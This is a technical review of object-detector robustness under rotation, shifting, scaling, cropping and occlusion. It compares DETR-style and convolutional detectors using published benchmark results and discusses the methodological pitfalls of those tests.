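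Abbas and Deny also compared rotating the object alone with rotating the object and background together. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the best networks did better when it turned with the object. Abbas and Deny infer that an upright background gives weaker networks useful clues, while a mismatch between object and background hinders the best ones. Two further results support this inference: rotating only the background lowered the accuracy of the weaker networks, and removing the natural background raised the accuracy of only the best ones.

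Training may also explain part of this result. The Noisy Student models, one group of strong networks, had seen rotated images in training, so a rotated photograph was more familiar to them than a rotated object in an upright scene. But the SWAG models, another strong group, had trained only with cropping and flipping and showed the same preference.

For detectors, this means that a result from rotating one object cannot substitute for a result from rotating the whole image, or vice versa. ContextShift's rAUC of 0.57 might have been higher or lower if the scenes had turned too, and the direction could differ between detectors. RF-DETR's backbone was trained on a huge image collection, like the best classifiers, but that alone doesn't show that it uses backgrounds in the same way. The missing experiment would compare detection scores for the same objects in four versions of each picture: unchanged,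 with the object turned, with the background turned, and with both turned.

Rotating a flat cut-out also cannot show the new sides that a real object exposes when it tips over. ContextShift can turn a picture of a car on its side, but it cannot show the car's underside. Most of the classifiers that Abbas and Deny tested did slightly worse when a rotation exposed new sides of an object than when it only turned the object within the picture. The axis of rotation also matters, because an object that spins like a car on a turntable stays upright and mostly shows familiar views. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), the detector YOLO-v3 named 93.8% of such views correctly, although the test used 13 objects selected because YOLO-v3 detected them well.

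*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that people and networks both did very well on upright objects, but that people with unlimited viewing time did clearly better on unusual poses. In the study by Abbas and Deny, the best classifier mistook a cannon turned by 90 degrees for a harp or a guillotine. Networks seem to have less trouble with real photographs. Accuracy was on average only 5.2% lower on pictures that people had taken while walking around everyday objects than on ordinary photographs. However, people who walk around a chair rarely photograph it from below, so this set probably contains few of the hardest views.

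Accuracy falls further when rotation is combined with a change in size. When Abbas and Deny both rotated and resized objects, they could predict most networks' accuracy by multiplying the accuracies for each change alone. A network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones would be right on about 56% of objects with both changes. If detectors behave the same way, testing one change at a time overestimates how well they would detect a distant, overturned car.

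Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, tested detectors directly on people who kneel, squat or bend over. They rendered 200 construction scenes with the same human figures first standing and then in poses taken from real sites. The convolutional detector YOLO11s found 54.6% of the standing figures, but its detection rate fell by about 17 percentage points when the figures changed pose.

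A kneeling person is also shorter in the image, which could explain the difference. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues selected 130 figures that hardly overlapped with others, for which the loss was 29 points. The loss fell to 18 points when they shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, and to 25 when they enlarged the posed figures instead, so height explains only part of it. The detector had been fine-tuned on just 200 photographs of construction sites, so the exact numbers may not hold for other detectors. OWLv2, which finds objects from a written description and was not fine-tuned, lost about 15 points across all the figures, but its loss on the 130 selected ones was not statistically significant.

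The same study shows how filtering can remove unusual poses from training data. The company's software estimates the joint positions of each person it finds and discards uncertain estimates. By four measures, people in low poses passed this filter 26% to 66% as often as others, and they made up about 2% of the remaining examples.

### Why aerial images are different

Photographs taken by people usually show objects upright, since cars stand on their wheels and photographers hold their cameras level. Training seldom adds other orientations. *CAppleNet* (2026), a study of apple detection, notes that the widely used YOLO software from Ultralytics leaves random rotation off by default. A detector trained this way gets few examples from which to learn what a sideways bus looks like. The training data seem to be a major cause of detectors' weakness under rotation, since Zlotnikov and colleagues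 raised the rAUC of a retrained YOLO26M on rotated images from 0.59 to 0.82 by including rotated objects in its training.

Seen from directly above, ships and parked cars can point in any direction, and no direction is standard, so aerial training images already contain many orientations. Developers often add more by rotating the images. *RMK RetinaNet* (2026), for example, rotated its training images at random by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

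Aerial detectors also usually draw oriented boxes, which add a fifth number, the angle, to the usual centre, width and height. An upright box fits a slanted ship badly. If the ship fills a rectangle of 100 by 20 pixels and lies at 45 degrees, its upright box is 85 pixels on a side, and 72% of the box is water. Oriented boxes also solve the problem of labelling rotated images, since turning an image by 30 degrees adds 30 degrees to the angle and leaves the width and height unchanged.

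*Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) adapts RT-DETR and D-FINE to oriented boxes. In its decoder, each object query gathers information from points sampled around its current box, and these points rotate with the predicted angle. Predicting an angle creates some difficulties, because angles of 1 and 179 degrees describe almost the same box but are far apart as numbers, and a square box looks the same after a quarter turn. *RiO-DETR* (2026), another DETR-style detector for aerial images, therefore treats the angle as periodic, so that values at opposite ends of the range count as close.

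Varied training images do not guarantee that a detector is equally accurate at all orientations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, rotated aerial photographs by multiples of 90 degrees, which loses no image information. RTMDet, an ordinary convolutional detector, was still less accurate on the rotated photographs.

Wu and colleagues then designed a network with equivariance to such turns built in. It applies each filter in eight orientations, so when the image turns, the filter responses turn with it and change places in a fixed order. Ordinary networks typically shrink a feature map by keeping every second position, which can break this equivariance. In a row of eight, a network might keep positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, but after a half-turn the same rule keeps what were positions 8, 6, 4 and 2. Wu and colleagues added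 a layer that first reduces the row to seven, so that the rule keeps the same positions before and after the half-turn.

On DOTA, a standard collection of aerial images, the exactly equivariant network scored 79.1 mAP, compared with 78.5 for a version without the extra layer and 78.9 for RTMDet, an ordinary network. The gain over RTMDet is very small, but the equivariant network needed only about a third as many parameters and lost less accuracy when the test images were rotated. The version without the extra layer moved closer to exact equivariance as it trained on the aerial images, although its training objective did not reward equivariance. A network can therefore learn much of what the exact design builds in if it sees enough examples in every orientation, though RTMDet's drop in accuracy under quarter turns shows that this learning can remain incomplete.

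## What happens when an object is moved, resized, cropped or repeated?

Detectors perform much better on a shifted object than on a rotated one, because a shift changes only the object's position and surroundings. The table shows ContextShift's results for the other three geometric changes, given as the mean across the five detectors with the range in brackets.

| Measure, altered objects only | Shift | Shrinking | Enlargement |
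|---|---|---|---|
| rAUC | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.02) | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.83) | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.06) |
| Missed detections | +16.4% (−0.2% to +40.7%) | +106.2% (+41.4% to +168.1%) | −8.5% (−12.3% to −5.4%) |
| False detections | −19.8% (−28.9% to −2.5%) | −17.9% (−36.2% to +5.4%) | +4.7% (−2.9% to +8.9%) |
| Accepted boxes | −9.3% (−17.7% to −5.7%) | −18.9% (−27.1% to −12.2%) | +4.6% (+3.0% to +6.5%) |

Zlotnikov and colleagues' main table gives the figure for shifts as −16.4%. This must be a misprint, because the five figures in their appendix average +16.4%.

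### Moving an object across the picture

ContextShift moves each object by four distances. These are probably 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the image's size, the shifts listed for the paper's retraining experiment. A car moved this far may leave the road or end up near the image border, so a drop in performance can come from the new position or the new surroundings.

Of the two convolutional detectors, Faster R-CNN lost the most when objects were shifted, with the lowest rAUC (0.89) and 41% more missed detections, while YOLO26M lost nothing. The three DETR-style detectors lay in between, with rAUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 and 9% to 21% more missed detections. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so one might have expected shifts to hurt the DETR-style detectors most. Even for Faster R-CNN the absolute loss is moderate, at most 12 additional misses per 100 shifted objects by the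 calculation used for rotated objects.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Much smaller movements can also change a detector's output. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* placed each COCO image on a black canvas in four positions, which differed by at most one pixel in each direction. It then searched for the best and worst positions for each image to find the highest and lowest AP these shifts could produce. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, AP ranged from 53.9 to 59.0 for RetinaNet, from 55.7 to 62.1 for Faster R-CNN, and from 49.2 to 57.3 for CenterNet, a one-stage detector that locates objects by their centres. In one photograph, a detector labelled the same animal an elephant in one position and a cow in another.

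These gaps of 5 to 8 points are between the best and worst positions. The score without any shift lay near the middle of each range, so a random one-pixel shift should lower the score very little on average. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, the gap for RetinaNet on a sample of 100 images grew to 21.5 points. Some of that growth is inevitable, because the best and worst of 256 positions will be further apart than the best and worst of four.

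A main cause is that the network shrinks a feature map by keeping only every second value, a step that can also break equivariance under rotation. After a one-pixel shift, a thin edge may fall on the discarded values and disappear. Blurring the map slightly before discarding values reduced the gap from 5.1 to 3.4 points for RetinaNet and from 6.4 to 4.6 for Faster R-CNN. Photographers' habit of centring their subjects seems to matter less, since the gaps were still 4.8 to 5.8 points on aerial images, where objects have no usual place in the frame.

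The study included no DETR-style detector, but DETR's convolutional backbone also shrinks its feature maps. Transformers seem to be affected too. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) shifted photographs by up to 6 pixels and measured image classifiers' accuracy at the worst shift. A transformer designed to avoid this loss of detail did consistently better than standard vision transformers.

### Centre and border

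Detectors are less accurate near the edge of a picture. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divided each COCO image into a central rectangle and four rings around it, and computed AP separately for the objects centred in each zone. The outer ring covers 36% of the image and the central rectangle only 4%. All 13 models tested had their lowest AP in the outer ring and their highest in the central rectangle. The table shows five of them, including three one-stage convolutional detectors (GFocal, VFNet and YOLOv5-m).

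| Detector | AP, whole image | AP, outer ring | AP, centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 40.1 | 29.8 | 45.7 | 15.9 |
| GFocal | 40.1 | 31.1 | 43.8 | 12.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.1 | 36.3 | 51.2 | 14.9 |
| VFNet | 46.2 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 12.1 |
| YOLOv5-m | 45.2 | 36.0 | 46.7 | 10.7 |

Object size does not explain the gap between centre and border. In three detectors, including Deformable DETR, the gap stayed above 10 points when Zheng and colleagues compared only objects of similar size.

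To test whether position itself caused the gap, they cut out the 14,976 objects in the test photographs of PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes. They scaled the objects to one size and placed them in a 3-by-3 grid on a black background. GFocal did no better in the middle cell than in the others, and objects from the centre of their original photographs were still easier to detect in every cell. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the objects themselves. People point the camera at their subject, so objects near the edge may more often be blurred or incomplete, and the training images contain fewer of them.

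This experiment used a single convolutional detector, and the outer cells were 200 pixels wide, so an object in one of them could still be some way from the border. Two other studies found that position does matter near the edge. Wloka and Tsotsos (2020), in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, pasted objects into large landscapes and moved an 800-by-800-pixel crop window around each one. The object stayed in the same place in the landscape, and only its distance from the edge of the crop changed. This separates position from context better than ContextShift's shifts do. Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, did worse near the borders, especially in the corners, and mainly on small objects.

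A likely reason is padding. A filter at the edge of an image extends past the last pixel, so the network fills in the missing values, usually with zeros. Each further layer spreads the effect inwards. Users often cut large aerial images into tiles, and Wloka and Tsotsos point out that the detector may miss objects along the cuts unless the tiles overlap enough.

Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, also found that Mask R-CNN's confidence fell as small objects approached the border, even when they were still fully visible. Confidence did not fall for objects that filled more than a quarter of the image. The network detected some people when only an arm was in the frame.

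When Szabó and Horváth shifted COCO images so that one object touched the border, accuracy fell by around 15%. Their shift wraps the image around, so whatever leaves on one side reappears on the other. This can cut other objects in half, which may explain part of the drop.

They also trained small networks to outline handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. After training only on digits near the centre, the networks' error measure was about 16,000 times higher for digits near the edge. After training only on digits near the edge, it was 1.9 times higher for digits in the centre. Evidently, networks can learn to handle the border if the training images include objects near it.

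### Shrinking and enlarging

Shrinking an object destroys information. If a 100-by-60-pixel object loses three quarters of its width and height, only 375 of its 6,000 pixels remain. A zebra's 3-pixel stripes would become narrower than one pixel and blur into grey. The tester still knows the correct box and class, but the image may no longer contain enough evidence to determine them. ContextShift's shrinking test, whose strongest level is probably a 75% reduction, is therefore partly a test of resolution. Without testing people on the same images, it is hard to tell how many misses a better detector could avoid.

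All five detectors improved when objects were enlarged, even though enlargement only interpolates between existing pixels and so adds no detail. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that larger objects are closer to the sizes most common in training. An enlarged object also covers more cells of the network's feature map. So small size is probably a handicap in itself, apart from the loss of detail. A tester could separate the two effects by shrinking an object and then enlarging it back to its original size, which removes detail but keeps the size.

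In ContextShift, all five detectors had similar rAUCs under shrinking, despite DETR's weakness on small objects. Missed detections rose least for Deformable DETR (41%) and most for Faster R-CNN (168%). YOLOS, a detector built entirely from a transformer, is even weaker than DETR on small objects. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) measured its mAP on them at only 16.

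Shrinking lowered AP much less than rotation did, but it increased missed detections by a larger percentage. RF-DETR's misses rose by 123% under shrinking and 84% under rotation. These percentages are misleading because the two tests use different photographs. RF-DETR had missed far fewer of the objects in the shrinking test to begin with, probably because that test includes large objects, which the rotation test leaves out. By the earlier calculation, it lost about 15 to 22 of every 100 shrunken objects (assuming no more than one false detection per object) and at least 25 of every 100 rotated ones.

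Shrinking lowered the whole-image AP by 14%, which is puzzling because a 19% loss on one altered object among about seven should lower it by only about 3%. This may be because shrinking was the only geometric test that allowed overlapping objects. For example, when LaMa filled the hole left by a dining table, it may have erased parts of the cups on the table while their labels stayed in place. Alternatively, the software may have shrunk more than one object.

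Either explanation would complicate the paper's candidate analysis. When objects were shrunk, the candidate existence rate fell by 7.7% and the conditional score by only 1.2%. Zlotnikov and colleagues take this as evidence that small objects fail to produce boxes at all, but some of the missing boxes may instead belong to damaged neighbouring objects.

COCO's main score, mAP, drops when predicted boxes are slightly misplaced, which adds to the loss in tests that use it. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, moved a detector's predicted boxes by one pixel and found that mAP fell by 8.4% overall and by 23.1% on small objects. If an otherwise exact box is 4 pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 0.92 for an object 100 pixels square, which passes nine of COCO's ten thresholds, but 0.72 for an object 25 pixels square, which passes only five. ContextShift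 requires an IoU of only 0.5, so errors of this kind should have little effect on its results.

### Cropping

Cropping combines several of these changes. It cuts through objects at the new edge, removes part of the context and usually changes the scale, since most detectors resize their input to a standard size. If a tester crops a 1,000 by 800 pixel photograph to 500 by 400, and the detector resizes both versions to the same dimensions, everything in the crop becomes twice as wide and twice as high. Given the results for enlargement, a crop could improve detection of small objects that stay whole and worsen detection of objects that are cut. To measure the effect of cutting without the change in scale, the tester can paint the unwanted region black instead of removing it, although a large black area is itself unusual.

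Cropping an image also changes the coordinates that DETR has to predict, because DETR expresses them as fractions of the image's width and height. If a dog's centre is 500 pixels from the left edge of a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, its horizontal coordinate is 0.5. Removing the rightmost 400 pixels changes that coordinate to 0.83, although the dog's centre is still 500 pixels from the left edge.

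The labels of cut objects need care. A simple method, which *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) used for driving scenes, clips each box to the image and records how much of it lies outside:

truncation = 1 − (area of the clipped box) / (area of the full box).

If a crop removes 120 pixels of width from a box 200 pixels wide and 100 high, the clipped box measures 80 by 100 and the truncation is 0.6. The clipped box may still be too large for what remains of the object. If only a dog's tail is left, 80 pixels long and 20 high, a perfect detection would have an IoU of just 0.2 with the clipped box. As with rotation, it is safer to draw a new box around the visible part of the object's outline.

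The tester also needs a rule for slivers of objects left by a crop, such as the tip of an ear. If the tester deletes the label, finding the ear counts as a false detection. If the label stays, overlooking the ear counts as a miss, though few users would care about it. A reasonable compromise is to leave slivers out of the score, whether or not the detector finds them, and to report results for the other cut objects grouped by how much of each was cut off.

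No one seems to have directly measured how cropping affects DETR-style detectors, although Carion and colleagues used random crops in training. For an early convolutional detector, *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (2015) found that adding training examples of cut objects raised mAP by 1.5 points on slightly cut objects but did not help with moderately or heavily cut ones.

### Do object queries tie DETR to certain positions?

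Carion and colleagues plotted the boxes that 20 of DETR's 100 object queries produced across all COCO validation images. Each query's boxes were concentrated in several combinations of image region and box size. One query might mostly produce small boxes on the left, for example, and another wide boxes near the bottom. Almost all the queries also produced some boxes that spanned most of the image.

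DETR's object queries contribute very unevenly to its detections. Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, counted the predictions with a confidence above 0.8 in two versions of DETR. In each version, one "main query" made about 7.5% of them, compared with 1% if all queries contributed equally. It mostly detected medium to large objects near the centre of the image. When Zou and colleagues removed this query's output from DETR-R101, a version with a deeper backbone, mAP fell from 0.435 to 0.367, a loss of 16%. This loss is larger than the query's share of predictions, possibly because mAP gives every class equal weight and the query was especially active in classes with relatively few objects in COCO, such as airplanes, trains and bears.

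Zou and colleagues trace the imbalance to training. They continued training DETR on PASCAL VOC and found that the main query received much larger updates than any other. In their view, a query that happens to do well early gets most of the training signal, and the others have little chance to catch up.

The drop in mAP measures how much the main query contributes to detection on ordinary images. It does not show that DETR fails when an object leaves the centre. Zou and colleagues removed the query's output after the decoder had finished, when the other queries had already predicted different objects or "no object", so none could replace the missing box. If a dog moves from the centre to a corner, a different query may detect it just as well. A direct test would move the dog in small steps, record which query detects it each time, and check whether the detection score falls where one query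 takes over from another.

The available evidence suggests that query specialisation has a modest effect at most. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, DETR's gap between centre and border was 3.2 points larger than that of GFocal, which has no object queries. This difference may partly reflect DETR's strength on large objects, which are more common in the centre. Deformable DETR, whose basic version also starts from queries that are the same for every image, had only 9% more missed detections when ContextShift shifted objects.

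However, uneven accuracy across the image may be harder to correct in DETR-style detectors. Zheng and colleagues gave objects near the border more weight in the training loss and measured how much AP varied between the five zones. On PASCAL VOC, the variance fell from 53.6 to 41.6 for GFocal, but only from 47.6 to 46.7 for DINO, a DETR-style detector unrelated to the DINOv2 backbone. They suspect this is because DETR-style training pairs each object with a single query, whereas GFocal learns from many positions around each object.

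### Many copies of one object

Carion and colleagues made a synthetic image with 24 giraffes, and DETR found them all, although no COCO training image contains more than 13. If queries specialised by class, DETR might have run out of "giraffe" queries. This is a single picture of one class, but it is good evidence against a strict division of queries by class.

In a larger experiment in the paper's supplement, Carion and colleagues tested how well DETR detects objects as their number approaches the number of queries. They repeated a picture of one object on a 10-by-10 grid and hid some cells at random, so the number of visible copies changed but their size did not. They ran the test with 100 different random masks and with several classes. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible and missed more and more beyond that. With all 100 visible, it found only about 30.

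DETR can output at most 100 boxes, which is enough to find all 100 copies. Carion and colleagues think it probably misses some because such images are far from anything in the training data. In addition, no training image contains more than 63 objects, so at least 37 of the 100 queries had "no object" as their correct answer in every training image. That could explain why DETR doesn't use every query to detect an object, but not why it finds fewer copies in a full grid than in a half-empty one.

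## How much of an object can be hidden before it is missed?

Detectors can often find an object that is partly hidden. In one test on pedestrians, the number of people found dropped sharply only when more than half of the body was hidden. The best-known occlusion test of DETR instead covers random parts of the whole photograph with black squares, so it is harder to tell how much of any one object can be hidden before DETR misses it.

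### Black squares on COCO photographs

Zou and colleagues divided each photograph into a grid of 10 by 10 patches and blacked out 20, 40, 60 or 80 patches at random. They ran the test four times on DETR and two convolutional detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The table shows each detector's mAP, with the drop from the previous row in brackets.

| Patches turned black | DETR | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
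|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.342 | 0.304 | 0.299 |
| 40% | 0.161 (−53%) | 0.137 (−55%) | 0.132 (−56%) |
| 60% | 0.042 (−74%) | 0.040 (−71%) | 0.027 (−80%) |
| 80% | 0.013 (−69%) | 0.014 (−65%) | 0.012 (−56%) |

The paper concludes that DETR handles a small amount of occlusion better than Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, but not the loss of most of the image. DETR has the highest mAP at 20, 40 and 60% occlusion, but this doesn't mean that it loses less of its score as occlusion increases. From 20 to 40%, all three detectors lose almost the same share of their mAP, and YOLOv5 loses a smaller share than DETR from 40 to 60% and from 60 to 80%. At 80%, DETR keeps 3.8% of the score it had at 20%, compared with 4.0% for Faster R-CNN and 4.5% for YOLOv5.

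The table has no scores for the unmasked photographs, so we can't tell how much the first 20% of black patches lowered each detector's mAP. If DETR had started at 0.50 and YOLOv5 at 0.44 (both figures are invented), each would have lost just under a third of its mAP, and DETR would have been the better detector but no more robust.

Some of DETR's lead may also come from a closer fit to its training data. Zou and colleagues used COCO128, which consists of the first 128 images of COCO's 2017 training set, according to Ultralytics' *COCO128 Dataset*. Detectors trained on COCO were trained on these same images many times, without the black squares. The set is also small enough that a few objects in a rare class can shift the mAP. At COCO's average of seven objects per image, it has about 900 objects, spread over 71 classes.

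When scoring the detectors, Zou and colleagues ignored predicted boxes that overlapped the target by less than 50%, which probably removed many false detections, including any on the black squares. They also don't mention adjusting the labels for the hidden areas. COCO's boxes enclose only the visible part of an object. If black squares cover the left half of a dog, a detector that correctly boxes the right half therefore has an IoU of 0.5 with the old label, which passes only one of COCO's ten thresholds.

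Finally, the percentages measure how much of the image is hidden, which can differ from how much of each object is hidden. An object that fits inside one patch is either entirely visible or entirely hidden. When 80 of the 100 patches are black, 80% of such objects are hidden, and no detector could find them. Even an object spread over four patches is completely hidden in about 40% of cases. Much of the collapse at 60 and 80% was therefore unavoidable.

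In a second test, Zou and colleagues covered the most informative parts of the objects first. In their example with 20% covered, DETR found a potted plant and a vase, both with more than 90% confidence, while the other two detectors found only one of the two classes, with less than 80% confidence. From 40% upwards, all three made false detections and missed objects. These are observations on example images, without scores for the whole set. Zou and colleagues also tested stickers optimised to deceive a detector, which are attacks rather than simple changes to a photograph.

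### What pictures of attention can show

Zou and colleagues explain DETR's results with pictures of its attention weights. When black patches cover part of an object, the attention falls mainly on the visible part. As more patches turn black, the attention spreads out and no longer focuses on the object. They think the transformer compensates for the missing part with information from the rest of the image, until too little is left.

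This explanation is plausible, but the pictures are weak evidence for it because they show only one example at the four levels of masking. There are no equivalent pictures for YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, which may also rely on the visible parts, so the pictures cannot explain a difference between the detectors. It is also unclear whether the object becomes unrecognisable because attention spreads out, or attention spreads out because the object has become unrecognisable.

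DETR's attention also cannot simply skip the black patches. In a 640 by 960 pixel photograph, each patch covers six cells of DETR's grid, but the convolutional backbone has already mixed every cell with its surroundings, so the black pixels also affect the visible cells next to them. A more convincing test would set the attention weights of the black cells to zero and measure whether AP rises or falls.

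In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) examined both accuracy and attention in image classifiers. They hid the same share of each image with squares of different sizes. Relative to people's accuracy on the same kinds of image, the accuracy of Swin, a transformer, fell much more with squares of 4 pixels or less than with larger ones. In ViT, another transformer, attention to the visible parts of the object also weakened as the squares shrank. They attribute this to the way a transformer first cuts the image into small patches. A large square covers whole patches, which the network can disregard, while many tiny squares spoil nearly every patch a little.

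### Why the fill matters

A black square removes part of the picture but also adds a dark shape with four sharp edges. When a detector does worse, the tester cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the missing information and how much from the added shape.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) showed how large the second effect can be in convolutional classifiers. Its best-known example, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is a photograph of a flatworm with some regions blanked out. Whichever regions were missing, ResNet-50 misclassified the image as something like "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle". A picture full of blank squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was apparently responding to the mask.

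Hiding scattered squares of an image seems to be especially disruptive. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), removing random squares of 16 by 16 pixels lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first. Lost information alone should have produced the opposite order. Grey squares did less harm than black ones, probably because the grey was the average colour of the training images.

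Kassaw and colleagues compared several fills on a larger scale, with objects from 23 classes. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three classifiers, including the transformers DeiT and Swin, when the cover hides more than half of the object.

| Cover | ResNet-50 | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| Black boxes | 54.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| White boxes | 50.3 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
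| Random noise | 46.0 | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| Zebra stripes | 40.5 | 35.9 | 76.2 |
| Objects cut out of COCO | 41.3 | 73.1 | 69.8 |
| Real occluders | 46.8 | 57.4 | 59.4 |

DeiT is 21 points more accurate than ResNet-50 when objects are covered with black boxes, but 5 points less accurate when they are covered with zebra stripes. Overall, though, the ranking of the 14 models tested changed little from one cover to another, and the study considers artificial covers a reasonable substitute for real ones for ranking models. They are a less reliable guide to how much accuracy a model loses. Real occluders reduced the two transformers' accuracy far more than black boxes did, although part of that difference may come from the photographs, since the artificial covers were added to pictures of unoccluded objects.

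Detectors can report the cover itself as an object. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) added plain ovals to street scenes and prompted Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, with "object on the street". The model detected 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones. A detector limited to COCO's 80 classes has no class for an oval, but it might mistake a black rectangle for a television.

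Farkya, Daniels and colleagues (2022), in *Saccade Mechanisms for Image Classification, Object Detection and Tracking*, ran DETR on 800 masked COCO images. Its mAP was much higher when they kept only the patches that contained labelled objects than when they kept random patches. They see this as a way to save data, since a camera could skip the rest of the scene. But if everything except the objects is black, the mask also shows DETR where the objects are.

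A useful control would place the same squares only on the background. If AP still fell, hidden parts of the object could not be the reason, though lost context could be. Repeating the test with several fills would show how much the result depends on the colour or texture of the squares.

### Real objects in the way

Masking random patches approximates real occlusion poorly because real occluders have their own shape and texture, as Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*. A parked car also hides one connected part of a pedestrian, usually the legs, and leaves most of the street visible.

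Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, measured the effect of hiding an object separately from that of hiding its surroundings. They pasted people, animals and plants cut out of COCO onto photographs of six kinds of vehicle, and varied how much of the vehicle and of the area around it the cutouts covered. The table shows the scores of a Faster R-CNN trained on unoccluded objects. Only its most confident box counted, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Without occlusion, it scored 98.0.

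| Vehicle covered | 0–20% of surroundings covered | 20–40% | 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 88.8 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| 40–60% | 72.9 | 66.0 | 60.7 |
| 60–80% | 46.3 | 36.1 | 27.0 |

With most of the surroundings visible, Faster R-CNN still found nearly three quarters of the vehicles that were about half covered. The surroundings mattered more as the vehicle became harder to see. Covering more of the surroundings lowered detection by 5 points in the top row and 19 in the bottom row. Some of this loss may come from the pasted objects interfering with detection, not from missing context. Zou and colleagues' random patches hide objects and surroundings together, so their scores mix the two effects.

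Wang and colleagues also tested which stage of Faster R-CNN fails. At the heaviest occlusion, its score rose from 27.0 to 46.9 when they replaced its classifier with one that recognises objects from their parts, and to 59.8 when they also replaced the stage that proposes candidate regions. Both stages therefore contribute to the misses. DETR has no separate stage for candidate regions, so this diagnosis does not apply to it directly.

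The most detailed measurements of how detection changes with the share of an object hidden are for pedestrians. For *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) collected 724 images showing 820 pedestrians, with between 0 and 99% of the body hidden by real or pasted objects. Their software estimates the hidden share by checking which joints are visible, then adding up the surface area of the visible body parts with a method doctors use to assess burns. The pedestrians are grouped into ten levels of occlusion, from 0–9% to 90–99%, with at least 55 people in each.

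The seven detectors tested were all trained on COCO, and none was DETR-style. In general, the share of people detected fell substantially only beyond 50% occlusion, but for RetinaNet the decline began at about 30%. The exact turning points are uncertain because, with 55 people at an occlusion level, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The decline was similar whether or not the person's head was visible. Hidden legs may matter more than a hidden head. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that pedestrian detectors performed worst when lower-body joints were hidden, as when someone stands behind a car.

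SSD and SSDlite, two fast one-stage detectors, found the most people at high levels of occlusion, but they also produced roughly 100 times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN. For one partly hidden pedestrian, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, including a correct one with 88% confidence. SSD returned 84 boxes, and its correct one had a confidence of about 20%, low enough that an ordinary threshold would have discarded it.

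Results from different pedestrian datasets are hard to combine, because "heavy" occlusion means 35 to 75% hidden in CityPersons and more than 80% in EuroCity Persons. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, counts objects in shadow as fully occluded. Occlusion also makes the visible part of a person smaller, so some misses that testers blame on occlusion may be due to small size. In an example from *Occlusion for Free* (2026), an occluded pedestrian's box was short enough to imply a distance of 20.8 metres, while the depth estimate was 13.6 metres.

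Whether a detector misses an object also depends on what is hiding it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) counts people hidden by scenery separately from people hidden by other people. Crowds create an extra problem for detectors that use non-maximum suppression, which deletes boxes that overlap too much. If two people's boxes are equally high and 50 pixels wide, and one is 15 pixels to the right of the other, their IoU is 35 / 65, or 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would delete one of the boxes even if it had found both people. DETR-style detectors avoid this error, but they still have to assign each person to a different query, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) points out that removing suppression does not by itself solve severe occlusion.

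Some losses are unavoidable for any detector. Kassaw and colleagues found that people correctly named 94.7% of unoccluded objects, 86.2% of those up to half hidden and 80.0% of those more than half hidden. The best classifier, a version of Swin, scored 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2%, about 3 points behind people on the hidden objects. The gap was larger when a fence-like pattern of thin lines covered the objects, although only five people took part in that comparison.

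### Occluded COCO and Separated COCO

COCO contains many naturally hidden objects, but its labels do not identify them. An early shortcut was to select images in which boxes overlap. *Deep Occlusion-Aware Instance Segmentation with Overlapping BiLayers* (2021) found 1,005 such images in the validation set, and a model scored about 3 AP lower on them than on the full set. Overlapping boxes don't always mean occlusion, though, since the boxes of two diagonal objects can overlap heavily even when the objects don't touch.

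Zhan, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Tri-Layer Plugin to Improve Occluded Detection*, used object outlines instead. They first trained a network to complete partly hidden outlines by pasting objects over one another and having it predict the covered part. On 450 objects with hand-drawn full outlines, its predictions had a mean IoU of about 0.82.

The software then compares each pair of touching objects. Suppose a person stands in front of an umbrella. The completed umbrella extends behind the person and overlaps the person's visible outline, but the completed person hardly overlaps the visible umbrella, so the umbrella must be the hidden object. A second network then estimates the distance of both objects, and the software discards the pair unless the umbrella is further away.

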